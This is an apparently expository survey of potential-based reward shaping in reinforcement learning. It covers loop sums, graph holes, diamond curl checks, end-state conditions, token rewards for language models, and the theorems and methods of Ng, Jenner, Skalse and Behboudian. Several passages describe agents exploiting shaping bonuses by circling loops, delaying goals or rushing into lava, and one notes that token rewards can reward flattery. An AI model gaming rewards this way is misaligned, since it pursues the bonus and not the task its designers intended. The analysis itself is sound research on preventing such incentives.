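*Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) uses undiscounted potential differences for average rewards. It justifies them by splitting a loop into a way out and a way back. Shaping removes on the way back whatever it added to the expected total on the way out. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) extends the method to potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. The agent then has to add the potential back to its learned value estimates when it chooses an action, which lets it recover the best policy for the base reward even if the potential was based on bad advice.

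Discounted shaping would be a mistake for an agent that maximises average reward. In the example with potentials 0, 10 and 20 and γ = 0.9, the shaping rewards on the loop through all three states sum to −3, an average of −1 per step. On the loop between A and B, they sum to 9 − 10 = −1 over two steps, an average of −0.5 per step. These rewards would push the agent towards the shorter loop, although they are harmless under discounting.

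In a task that ends, a constant bonus can reward the agent for delaying. Suppose the agent is one step from a goal worth 5, can wait as long as it likes, and has γ = 0.9. The table compares a bonus of 1 per step with the matching potential, which is −10 in every state except the end state, where it is 0.

| Plan | Base reward | With the bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish now | 5 | 6 | 15 |
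| Wait one step, then finish | 4.5 | 6.4 | 14.5 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With the bonus, the best plan is never to finish. The potential also adds 1 for each step of waiting, but it adds 0.9 × 0 − (−10) = 10 for the final step, which equals the discounted value of an endless stream of bonuses. It therefore adds 10 to the value of every plan, so finishing at once is still best.

A negative bonus has the opposite effect and can make the agent hurry into any end state, even a bad one. Müller and Kudenko note that Sun and colleagues overlooked end states in their earlier analysis of constant reward shifts.

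### Where an episode can stop

The final reward in the last example depends on the end state having potential 0. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that other potentials can make the agent prefer a worse end state. In the example, the agent can move from one state to either of two end states, with base rewards of 0 and 100. The worthless end state has a potential of 1,000, the valuable one has a potential of 10, and the state before them has a potential of 0. After shaping, the two moves give rewards of 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worthless end state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

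For an episode that stops after N steps in state s_N, the shaping total is again γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), but its actions affect where and when the episode stops. Grześ therefore requires Φ(s_N) = 0. He had earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero, but this fails because the total then depends on the potential of the second-to-last state in the same way.

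The loop test leads to the same condition. If we give an end state an arrow to itself with no reward, the shaping reward on that arrow, −(1 − γ)Φ, must be zero. With γ below 1, this forces Φ = 0. With γ = 1, it holds for any Φ, and Grześ shows that equal potentials at all the goals are then enough. Under discounting, equal non-zero potentials are enough only if all episodes have the same length. If every end state has potential 10 and γ = 0.9, the leftover term is 9 for a one-step episode and 8.1 for a two-step episode, so the shaping favours shorter episodes.

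*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general condition for potentials that may depend on more than the current state. At each time t, the expected value of γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t must not depend on the action the agent takes at t. Setting the final potential Φ_N to zero meets this condition when Φ_t doesn't depend on that action. For bonuses that reward exploration, Forbes and colleagues meet the condition differently. The agent receives each bonus as it explores, and the last step of the episode subtracts their total, adjusted for discounting.

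Grześ also counts a time limit as the end of an episode. If training cuts an episode off in some state, that state needs potential 0 on that occasion, but it can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the usual potential at their limit of 324 steps, which with γ = 0.99 leaves a discounted remainder of at most about 4% of the largest potential. Learned potentials need particular care because, as Bahrpeyma points out, the learning process doesn't guarantee a zero at the end. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), whose potential changes throughout training, explicitly requires that zero.

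Meeting the condition preserves the best policy, but shaping can still mislead an agent early in training. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids, stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. Their potentials are negative before the end of the episode and zero at the end, so that step earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, with a potential based on straight-line distance, stepping into the lava earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Dying and reaching the goal bring the same discounted shaping total over the whole episode, so the lava is never the better choice in the long run. But during the first 500,000 training steps, agents with the wider view died in 53% of episodes under this potential, compared with 22.5% without shaping.

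## Can every small loop sum to zero while a large one does not?

Yes, this can happen if the task is undiscounted and its state graph has a hole, meaning a loop that no combination of small loops can build. The sum around that loop can be anything even when every small loop sums to zero, so a designer who checks only short loops because they take less work can miss it. With discounting, checking short loops detects more hidden incentives, and it detects all of them if the agent can reverse every move.

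A loop sum can differ from zero even where the graph has no hole. On any loop, a designer can put a reward of 1 on one arrow and 0 on the others, and the loop then sums to 1. This is impossible only in a graph without signed loops, which is a tree or several separate trees. A graph with even one two-way passage is not of this kind, because going there and back is a loop. Holes matter only for whether a designer who has checked that the small loops sum to zero can conclude that the large ones do too.

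### A ring of eight squares

An agent can move between squares that share a side on a three-by-three grid. The centre square is blocked, so the other eight form a ring. The shaping reward is 1 for each clockwise step and −1 for each anticlockwise step, and γ = 1.

Every trip to a neighbouring square and back sums to 1 − 1 = 0. These are the only small loops, because each of the four two-by-two blocks contains the blocked centre. But a full clockwise lap sums to 8, which the agent can collect repeatedly.

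No short stretch of the ring looks wrong. Starting from one corner and going clockwise, the designer can assign the squares potentials of 0 to 7, which match the reward for seven of the eight pairs of neighbours. On the last pair the potential drops by 7 while the reward is still 1, a misfit of 8. The Penrose stairs, an impossible staircase, are similar because each flight climbs to the next, yet the last one arrives at the bottom of the first.

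If the centre is opened and the rewards on the outer steps stay the same, the agent can walk round four small circuits, one for each two-by-two block. Taken clockwise, the four circuits together cover each outer step once and cross each passage between the centre and a side square once in each direction. If every there-and-back trip sums to zero, the rewards for those crossings cancel, and the four circuits together sum to 8, the same as the ring. At least one of them must then have a nonzero sum and fail the check.

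If moves to and from the centre earn nothing, each circuit sums to 2. The designer can set the rewards for those moves so that three of the circuits sum to zero, but then the fourth sums to 8.

Counting the independent loops gives the same answer. The open grid has 24 transitions and 9 squares, so it has 24 − 9 + 1 = 16 independent loops, and the 12 there-and-back trips and 4 circuits account for all of them. The blocked grid has 16 transitions and 8 squares, so it has 16 − 8 + 1 = 9 independent loops, and the 8 there-and-back trips and the ring account for all of those.

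### Holes depend on which loops count as small

*Hodge Laplacians on Graphs* (Lim, 2015) works through a smaller ring, with four points and a flow of 2 along each edge. The small loops are triangles, and a ring of four contains none, so the flow passes every check even though it sums to 8 around the ring. No potential can produce this flow, because it would have to rise by 2 four times and still end at its starting value. A ring of three points is itself a triangle, so checking triangles reveals its sum of 6. Adding a hub joined to every point on a larger ring also removes the hole, because triangles then fill the middle.

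In the language of topology, a reward is closed if it passes all the small checks and exact if it is a potential difference. Every exact reward is closed. The first cohomology group records how far the reverse fails. It treats two closed rewards as the same if they differ only by a potential difference, and its dimension is the number of holes:

holes = independent loops − independent small loops checked.

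The blocked grid has 9 − 8 = 1 hole and the open grid has 16 − 16 = 0. If a designer checked only there-and-back trips, the same open grid would have 16 − 12 = 4 holes. Yan and colleagues note that there is often no canonical choice of which loops to fill in. A grid has no triangles to fill in, but *Representing Edge Flows on Graphs via Sparse Cell Complexes* (2023) works with cells that need not be triangles, so the four small circuits could be filled in instead.

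A closed reward splits into a potential difference and a harmonic part, which no potential can produce. Suppose the designer of the blocked grid puts 8 on one clockwise step, −8 on the same step backwards and 0 on all other steps. Every there-and-back trip still sums to zero, and a clockwise lap still sums to 8. The harmonic part is 1 on each clockwise step and −1 on each anticlockwise step. Subtracting it leaves 7 on one clockwise step and −1 on the other seven. These sum to zero around the ring, so they come from a potential.

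The subtraction removed the harmonic part, which is 1 per clockwise step. Its outgoing rewards balance at every square because they are 1 clockwise and −1 counterclockwise. Lim shows that every balanced flow on a ring of four has the same amount on every edge. The same is true of the ring of eight. The harmonic part therefore depends only on the sum around the hole, however the designer spread that sum over the steps.

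### Curl and diamonds

With discounting, a loop's sum depends on where the agent starts, so Jenner and colleagues compare short routes instead. They call a pair of two-step routes with the same start and the same end a diamond. If both routes lead from s to u, one through t and the other through t′, the curl of a reward R on the diamond is

[R(s, t) + γR(t, u)] − [R(s, t′) + γR(t′, u)].

Potential-based shaping has zero curl on every diamond, because each route contributes γ²Φ(u) − Φ(s). The converse needs a condition on the graph. A graph is diamond-complete if, whenever the agent can go from s to t or to t′, some state u can be reached in one step from both.

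Under the assumptions of Proposition 2 in Jenner and colleagues, a reward on a diamond-complete graph is conservative, and therefore potential-based, if its curl is zero on every diamond (their Theorem 4). The two-step checks are therefore enough to show that a reward on such a graph is potential-based.

The proof fills the gap between two endless routes with diamonds. The routes leave the same state s for t and t′, and by diamond-completeness both can reach some state u. The arrow from t to u and the first route's next arrow both start at t, so they complete to another diamond, and the same happens at t′. Repeating this step adds layers of diamonds between the routes, with i diamonds in the i-th layer.

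We now add up the curls, weighting layer i by γⁱ⁻¹. Each arrow inside the wedge appears in two diamonds with opposite signs, so it cancels. This leaves the difference between the two routes' totals and a remainder along the outer edge of the wedge. After N layers the remainder contains 2N rewards, each multiplied by γᴺ, so it is at most 2NγᴺC if no reward exceeds C in size. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, this bound is about 73 after 100 layers but only 0.09 after 1,000. The bound tends to zero as N grows, so if all the curls are zero, the two routes have equal totals.

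At γ = 1 the remainder need not shrink, and the theorem fails. The ring of eight squares is diamond-complete, because both neighbours of any square lead straight back to it. Without discounting, all its curls are zero, yet a lap sums to 8. Diamond-completeness therefore does not rule out holes.

Many tasks that end lack the diamond property. An agent next to a goal can usually step into it or step away. The goal leads only to itself, so the two moves can form a diamond only if the agent can reach the goal in one step from the square it stepped away to. In a maze, that square is more than one step away from the goal.

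### When the agent can reverse every move

Suppose γ < 1 and the agent can undo any move in one step. The trips from s to one neighbour and back, and from s to another neighbour and back, then form a diamond. If its curl is zero, the two trips have the same discounted total. This holds for every pair of neighbours, so the total depends only on s. Call it c(s):

R(s, s′) + γR(s′, s) = c(s).

The same trip started from s′ gives

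R(s′, s) + γR(s, s′) = c(s′).

Multiplying the second equation by γ and subtracting it from the first removes R(s′, s):

(1 − γ²)R(s, s′) = c(s) − γc(s′).

Setting Φ(s) = −c(s)/(1 − γ²) turns this into R(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so R is potential-based.

The derivation involves only s and its neighbours, so it works on a graph of any shape. Loops around a hole need no separate check, and neither do the four small circuits of the open grid. A square with d neighbours needs d − 1 comparisons. Summed over the graph, this gives the number of transitions minus the number of states, which is exactly the number of conditions a discounted shaping reward has to meet. The ring needs 8 comparisons and the open grid needs 15.

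On the ring, stepping clockwise and back now gives 1 − γ, while stepping anticlockwise and back gives −1 + γ. The curl is the difference, 2(1 − γ), so the check detects the reward, but the curl is small when γ is close to 1. The table compares the curl with the gap in return between circling clockwise for ever and circling anticlockwise for ever.

| γ | Curl at each square | Gap between the two directions |
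|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 200 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 2,000 |

The wedge of diamonds between the two directions accounts for the mismatch. These diamonds all have the same curl, and layer i contains i of them, so their weights add up to 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 that sum is 10,000, and multiplying it by the curl of 0.02 gives 200.

The same sum gives a tolerance for any diamond-complete graph. If no curl exceeds ε in size, the totals of two endless routes from the same state differ by at most ε/(1 − γ)². To guarantee agreement to within 1 unit at γ = 0.99, a designer would have to keep every curl no larger than 0.0001 in size. A designer who dismissed discrepancies below 0.05 as rounding would accept the ring.

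The clockwise reward of 1 is harmless only if an anticlockwise step also earns 1, which makes the reward a constant bonus per step. If an anticlockwise step earns x, the two trips have the same discounted total when 1 + γx = x + γ, and for γ below 1 this forces x = 1. At γ = 1 the equation holds for every x, so comparing the trips no longer distinguishes a constant bonus from a reward for circling.

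### One-way corridors

Holes still matter under discounting when the agent can't turn back. Suppose a start state leads into two corridors, each ten one-way steps long, that meet again at a goal where the agent stays and earns nothing more. Each step in the right-hand corridor earns a bonus of 1, and steps in the left-hand one earn nothing. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return from the right-hand corridor is (1 − 0.99¹⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 9.56, higher than from the left.

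No diamond reveals this, because the first squares of the two corridors have no next state in common and there is only one way to go inside each corridor. The only diamonds are trivial ones whose two routes are the same, so every curl in the graph is zero. That would be true for any other reward on these arrows, so the designer has to compare the corridors from end to end.

If doors between the corridors let each step forward end in either one, the graph would be diamond-complete. Going right and then left would end in the same place as going left twice but earn 1 more, so the curl there would be 1.

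A one-way step into a goal raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If the agent can reverse every other move, there-and-back trips determine the potential of each state outside the goal, but they don't test the moves into the goal. With the goal's potential set to zero, the shaping reward for moving into it from state s must equal −Φ(s), which the designer can check for each such move.

### Text as a tree

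In text generation, the undiscounted loop test can have no loops to check. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the usual formal description, for example in *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), the state is the prompt followed by everything written so far, and each new token is added to the end. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that the model can never return to an earlier state, and they call the task tree-structured. Each state has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so two routes that separate never meet again.

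A tree has no signed loops, so at γ = 1 every reward on tokens is a potential difference. The potential of a text is the total reward on its tokens. With discounting, the potential of a text of t tokens is the discounted total divided by γᵗ. Rewards for flattery or wrong answers can also be written as potential differences in this way.

Suppose the model must answer a prompt with two words, each "yes" or "no". The prompt and its possible continuations form a tree with seven states and six arrows, so there are 6 − 7 + 1 = 0 independent loops. A bonus of 5 for writing "no" after "yes" equals the change in a potential that is 5 at that answer and 0 everywhere else, but the bonus can change which answer is best.

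The remedy is to join all finished texts into one end state, as for any undiscounted task with several endings. The example then has four states and six arrows, which makes three loops. In general, N finished texts from one prompt create N − 1 loops, each comparing the total reward of one text with that of another. These loops all sum to zero only if every finished text receives the same total. A harmless token reward can therefore change how the total is spread across a text's tokens, but it can't give one text a higher total than another.

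*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) allows either arrangement, because it treats writing as an undiscounted task that eventually enters a single absorbing state or one of a set of them.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ answers of ten tokens, and nearly as many loops. If the model can stop after any token, however, short loops are enough. For each text s and next token a, compare stopping now with writing a and then stopping:

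F(s, stop) = F(s, a) + F(sa, stop).

Here sa is the text s with a added. Every text except the empty one has one such comparison, which makes N − 1 in all, so they account for every loop. If they all hold, the potential is Φ(s) = −F(s, stop), and F(s, a) = Φ(sa) − Φ(s). When the model stops, the reward must then subtract whatever bonuses the model collected on the way. Nobody can check 10⁴⁷ comparisons either, but a designer can build this subtraction into the reward from the start.

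Researchers who train language models use the term "potential-based" with varying strictness. Rafailov and colleagues define two rewards as equivalent if they differ by Φ(next state) − Φ(current state). Without a condition at the end of the text, this definition would make every pair of token rewards equivalent. Their main theorem avoids this by requiring the value function, which serves as the potential, to be zero at all terminal states.

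Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a model to score whole chains of reasoning and add the score as a bonus when the final answer is correct. They present this as potential-based shaping. Any bonus on a tree can be described that way, so the description guarantees nothing. The bonus is meant to make some correct solutions worth more than others, so once the finished texts share an end state, the loops between those solutions have non-zero sums.

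*SHAPE* (2026) openly departs from the standard form, on the grounds that strictly preserving the original policy is suboptimal for chains of reasoning. It divides the reasoning into segments and applies a smaller discount factor to longer ones. With invented figures, a segment that raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.6 earns 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.07 if it is short and 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.02 if it is long. The same progress can earn a bonus or a penalty depending on how many tokens it took, because the method is meant to save tokens.

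### How history unrolls a loop

Text has no loops because each state contains all the preceding text, and adding memory to the states of any other task has the same effect. In the blocked grid at γ = 1, for example, the state could include a lap counter that goes up by 1 with each clockwise lap and down by 1 with each anticlockwise lap. A lap then ends on the same square with a different count, so it is no longer a loop. The reward of 1 per clockwise step now equals the change in a potential, defined as eight times the lap count plus the position on the ring. But the agent still gains 8 on every clockwise lap, so it has the same incentive to circle.

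One warning sign is that the potential rises by 8 each lap without limit. Another appears with discounting. A step there and back returns the agent to the same square and lap count, so the two-step comparison still gives 2(1 − γ). Recording the full path in the state removes this second sign, because the agent then never returns to any state.

Memory hides a loop only when it separates routes that would otherwise end in the same state, so a clock is less harmful than a record of the path. If the state contains only the square and the number of steps taken, a clockwise lap and four there-and-back trips both end on the starting square at step 8. Together they form a signed loop with sum 8 − 0 = 8, and the test works. Rafailov and colleagues use a similar state to describe image generation by diffusion, in which a model turns noise into a picture step by step. The state holds the prompt, the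 current image and the step number, but not the earlier images, so different routes can reach the same state.

In the method known as Self-Refine, a reasoning model drafts an answer, then repeatedly criticises and revises it. Zhang and colleagues observe that the resulting text is a "sequential unrolling" of the rounds, in which each revision depends on the draft before it and no loop closes. If every round earned a bonus, the model could keep collecting it, even though the graph of texts would contain no cycle to check. To find one, a designer would have to decide when two different texts represent the same stage of the work and merge them into one state. Zhang and colleagues consider this kind of recovery difficult and brittle in practice, because it depends on reliably recognising when the reasoning has returned to an earlier state.

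## Is potential-based shaping the only change that keeps the best policies?

Potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward that keeps the best policies in every environment and for every base reward. In a particular task, other changes can keep them too. For example, doubling the can-collecting robot's rewards did not change its best policies, even though the added reward had a positive loop sum. Designers who know more about the task when they choose F have more options.

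### The exact theorem

The theorem that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 takes the states, the actions, the discount factor and the shaping reward F as given. The transition probabilities and the base reward R can be anything. It has two halves:

- If F is potential-based, R + F has the same optimal policies as R, whatever the transition probabilities and whatever R.
- If F is not potential-based, there are some transition probabilities and some R for which no optimal policy under R + F is optimal under R.

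The second half shows only that other changes can do harm in some MDPs. Ng and colleagues write that such changes may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

For the first half, the cancellation along a single route is nearly enough, but a proof also has to cover chance. Klassen does this with Q(s, a), the best expected return after taking action a in state s. It satisfies

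Q(s, a) = average of [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the average is over the possible next states s′ and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the original equation with R + F in place of R and Q − Φ in place of Q. Every action in s therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the expected return of any fixed policy shifts in the same way, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

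The earlier bonus of 3 for going through Right instead of Left is an example of the second half. The designer set the bonus without knowing the base reward, and the shaped agent chooses wrongly whenever the base reward favours the left route by less than 3. For instance, if the base rewards are 10 on the left and 9 on the right, the totals become 10 and 12.

Doubling a reward R doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns an addition F that is chosen before the base reward and kept the same for every base reward. When a designer doubles R, F is a copy of R, so it changes whenever R does. Suppose instead that F is a copy of one particular reward R₀, and the base reward turns out to be −½R₀. The sum is then +½R₀, which reverses every preference.

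### When the designer knows which moves are impossible

The 1999 proof of the second half assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other. Most designers know more than this about which moves are possible. In a grid of 10 by 10 squares, the assumption allows 100 × 100 = 10,000 different moves, counting those that leave the agent where it is. An agent that can only step to a neighbouring square or stay put has 460. Ruling out the other 9,540 shrinks the set of environments in which F could do harm, so some shaping rewards that aren't potential-based might also be safe.

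Jenner and colleagues prove that in such a grid none do. In their version, the designer knows a graph of allowed transitions but not the probabilities, and the real environment may forbid more transitions than the graph does. They call F optimality-preserving if it keeps the best policies in every environment that fits the graph, for every base reward. For γ below 1 and bounded rewards, they prove that every conservative F is optimality-preserving (Theorem 3). The converse holds if the graph has "distinguishing actions", meaning that whenever s can lead to two different states s′ and s″, there are two different actions, one of which might lead to s′ and the other to s″. The agent then controls which of the two it reaches in at least one possible environment.

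The proof of the converse starts with a base reward of zero. Every policy is optimal under that reward, so if F preserves optimality, every policy must also be optimal under F alone. All the actions available in a state s therefore have the same best expected return, V(s). Two actions that lead from s to the same s′ must also have the same shaping reward, because otherwise one would be better in an environment where both are certain to lead there.

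Now take two endless routes from the same state s₀. As before, in a finite graph we only need to compare routes that leave each state by the same arrow every time. Together, two such routes use at most two arrows out of any state. Distinguishing actions then allow us to pick an environment in which the agent can follow either route with certainty. Because all actions are equally good, the first route s₀, s₁, s₂, … satisfies

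V(s₀) = F(s₀, s₁) + γV(s₁) = F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + γ²V(s₂) = …

The last term shrinks to zero, so V(s₀) is the discounted total of F along the first route and, by the same reasoning, along the second. The two totals are therefore equal, so F is conservative, and by Proposition 2 it comes from a bounded potential.

The step with the zero base reward shows that if F keeps the best policies for every base reward, all policies have the same expected return under F. Adding F then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it also keeps the whole ranking of policies.

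A maze meets the condition if the designer knows the squares and the four actions but not where the walls are. An agent might reach the northern neighbour by going north, reach the eastern one by going east, or stay where it is by walking south into a wall. Any two possible next squares could therefore be reached by different actions, so potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition. The same is true if the designer also doesn't know whether moves sometimes slip.

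The condition can fail where the agent cannot affect what happens. Suppose a task starts with a single available action, rolling a die, which leads to one of two states, and each of these leads straight to the end. A bonus of 5 for one outcome is not potential-based, because it makes one route worth more than the other. But it doesn't change the best policies, because the agent never has a choice. Jenner and colleagues leave open whether a condition weaker than theirs would be enough.

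### Rewards that cancel on average

*Inverse RL*, a set of online notes on the theorem, says that more changes might keep the best policies if the transition probabilities and the base reward are fixed in advance. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out those changes for tasks with finitely many states and γ below 1.

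One of them involves chance. Suppose an agent can either wait or flip a fair coin. Heads takes it to state H, tails takes it to state T, and on the next step it returns to the start. The designer adds 5 to the reward for heads, subtracts 5 for tails, and changes nothing else.

The loop from the start through H and back sums to +5, and the loop through T sums to −5. Discounting makes no difference, because the two loops have the same length and start with different rewards. No potential can produce this F. But the agent can only decide to flip, and flipping adds

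½ × 5 + ½ × (−5) = 0

on average. Every policy has the same expected return as before, so no incentive has changed. The profitable loop exists in the graph, but the agent has no way of choosing it.

Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, after their symbol for the random next state. It covers any change that keeps the average reward of each action in each state the same. Rewards for transitions that can't happen may take any value. If an action has only one possible outcome, the reward for that outcome can't change, so in a deterministic task redistribution can only change the rewards for impossible transitions.

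For a designer who knows the probabilities but not the base reward, the argument with a zero base reward gives the complete answer. All the actions in s must again have the same best expected return V(s) under F. Setting Φ(s) = −V(s) turns this into

average of F(s, a, s′) = average of [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]

for every state and action. So F must be a potential-based reward plus a redistribution. Any loop test that a designer applies in this situation should use each action's average reward, because the rewards on individual arrows can fail the test without affecting any choice.

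The redistribution is harmless only while the probabilities stay the same. If the agent swaps the fair coin for one that lands heads 60% of the time, each flip earns an extra 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 on average. If the amounts are 5,000 instead of 5, the biased coin adds 1,000 per flip on average, while the fair coin still adds nothing. Skalse and colleagues prove the general version as Theorem 4.2. A redistribution that is harmless in one environment can produce any average rewards in another, for all the states and actions whose probabilities differ between the two.

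### When the designer knows which actions are best

If the designer also knows the base reward, multiplying it by a positive constant is safe. The full set of safe changes is much larger. According to Theorem 3.2 of Skalse and colleagues, a new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old reward R₁ exactly when some function Ψ on the states satisfies

average of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

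for every state and action, with equality for the actions that were optimal under R₁ and for no others.

Ψ(s) is the best expected return from s under the new reward, and only the optimal actions achieve it. The changes already described fit the formula with different choices of Ψ. If V is the best expected return under R₁, redistribution has Ψ = V, multiplying by c has Ψ = cV, and potential-based shaping has Ψ = V − Φ.

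The condition is very permissive. The designer can pick any Ψ, work out the average reward that each optimal action must have, and give every other action anything lower. If Ψ is zero everywhere, each optimal action earns 0 on average and each inferior action earns a negative amount, which could be −1 or −1,000. Loops that contain inferior actions can therefore have almost any negative sum.

This freedom is hard to use, because a designer who knew the best action in every state would have little need for the agent to learn it. Less knowledge is sometimes enough, because a non-potential bonus also keeps the best policies if it is too small to close the gap between the best action and the next best.

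The class preserves only the best policies, so it can reorder the rest. Suppose three exits from a state are worth 10, 8 and 0, and the designer replaces these rewards with 0, −7 and −1. The first exit is still the best, but the worst exit now ranks above the second. An agent that fails to find the best exit may now choose the exit originally worth 0 over the one worth 8. Skalse and colleagues note that practical algorithms often don't reach a global optimum, and suggest it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies.

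A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and the constant β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. Theorem 3.3 of Skalse and colleagues shows that only potential-based shaping and redistribution leave such an agent's behaviour unchanged. Even doubling the reward changes it. With β = 1 and two actions whose values differ by 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time. Doubling the reward raises the difference to 2, and the agent then picks the better action 88% of the time.

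### Potentials that depend on actions, time or history

Designers can also keep the potential form but let Φ depend on more than the state. Advice often concerns actions, such as "go right here", and a potential on states can't express that directly. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced potentials on pairs of states and actions in 2003. In one of their forms the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

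where a′ is the action that the agent takes next.

In a graph whose points are pairs of states and actions, this is ordinary potential-based shaping. The difference is that the leftover term depends on the action the agent is choosing. After taking action a in s, the agent can expect a shaping total of −Φ(s, a). The matching term, γΦ(s, a), was part of the previous step's reward, so the agent doesn't count it when comparing actions in s.

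*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, gives an example of advice that confusingly penalises the action it was meant to promote. An expert who wants to encourage an action sets its potential to 1 and leaves all others at 0. Without discounting, taking the action then earns 0 − 1 = −1. To recover the right policy, the agent must choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a), where Q is its learned value under the shaped reward.

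Time is easier to handle. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential can change while the agent learns, as long as the shaping reward uses the potential of each state at the moment when the agent arrives there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t).

The leftover term is −Φ(s, t), which doesn't affect the agent's choices because the agent can't change its current state or the current time. Jenner and colleagues rederive both extensions from classical mechanics, where adding the time derivative of any function of position and time to the Lagrangian, the quantity that determines a system's path, doesn't change the path.

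When the potential changes over time, the plain loop test can reject a harmless reward. Suppose γ = 1 and the potential of every state equals the number of steps taken so far, except at the end state, where it is 0. Standing still or walking in circles earns 1 per step, so every loop in the state graph has a positive sum. But if the agent wastes k steps and then enters the end state, that last step earns 0 − k, which cancels everything the agent had collected. Adding the step count to the state fixes the test, because the agent can never return to the same state with the same step count, so no loops remain.

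Bonuses for exploration usually depend on the agent's history. Generalized Reward Matching keeps them from changing the best policies by subtracting each one later. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, describe a version with a fixed delay of D steps. If the agent receives a bonus of 1, it loses γ⁻ᴰ after D steps, or a suitably adjusted amount if the episode ends sooner. Discounted back to the time of the bonus, the deduction is exactly 1. The bonus must not depend on actions that the agent takes after receiving it. With γ = 0.99, the deduction grows exponentially with the delay, from 1.01 after one step to about 2.7 after 100.

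### An attempt to turn any reward into a potential

If potentials can depend on actions and time, perhaps some changing potential can imitate any bonus, including the one that sent the bicycle in circles. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2015. The expert supplies an arbitrary advice reward A(s, a). While the agent learns its task, a second learning process estimates the discounted future total of −A, and the agent uses the current estimate as its potential. Once the estimate has settled, it satisfies

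Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γ × average of Φ(s′, a′).

Rearranging the terms shows that γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals A(s, a) on average. The agent therefore receives the expert's advice as a shaping reward that looks potential-based. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that if Φ starts at zero, the leftover term is also zero, so the agent can simply follow its learned values.

They tested the method on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with the goal in the far corner, giving the advice reward for every attempt to move right or down. An agent that received this reward directly got worse over 100 episodes, as it discovered a loop that gave more reward than the goal. The agent with the converted reward learned faster than one without advice. The method also did well at balancing a pole on a moving cart.

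Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in the argument. The leftover is zero only for the first action the agent ever takes. At a later time t it is −Φₜ(s, a), which is no longer zero.

Suppose an agent circles forever, the advice reward is 1 per step, and γ = 0.9. The potential starts at 0 and settles at −10. From then on, each step has a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, the same bonus that the method was supposed to make safe. Counted from the first step, the shaping rewards have a discounted total of zero, because the agent receives less than the advice while the potential is falling. But an agent choosing what to do now compares future rewards, and once the potential has settled, the future shaping rewards for circling have a discounted total of 10. The converted bonus then gives the agent the same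 incentives as the original one.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a grid of four squares, with an expert who rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. Averaged over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not settle on the shortest route, and more exploration didn't help. Earlier tests had not revealed the problem because the advice in them encouraged good behaviour.

Adding Φₜ(s, a) back when the agent chooses an action restores the guarantee, and agents with this correction found the shortest route despite the bad advice. But with good advice, they learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Rewarding the agent for following advice makes the potential fall over time, so the correction subtracts more than the agent received earlier, which discourages the recommended actions.

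As a replacement, Behboudian and colleagues suggest policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the value of the advice separately and uses it to help choose actions. The weight on the advice falls to zero before training ends, so PIES preserves the best policy. It worked with good and bad advice on the four squares, and it sped up learning with good advice on the larger grid and the pole.

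### Correcting only the bonuses that mislead

Forbes and colleagues wanted agents to keep their exploration bonuses throughout training without later deductions cancelling them out. Their method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), lets the total future bonus depend on the agent's action. It changes a bonus only if that bonus would alter which actions are best.

Suppose the best action in a state has a base value of 10, another has 8, and only the second action earns a bonus. A bonus of 1.5 brings that action to 9.5, still below 10, so ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged. A bonus of 5 would bring it to 13, so ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 2. Potential-based methods allow neither bonus, because they require all actions in a state to have the same expected bonus total. If two actions are equally good under the base reward but one leads to larger bonuses, ADOPS raises the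 other's bonus until the two are equal again.

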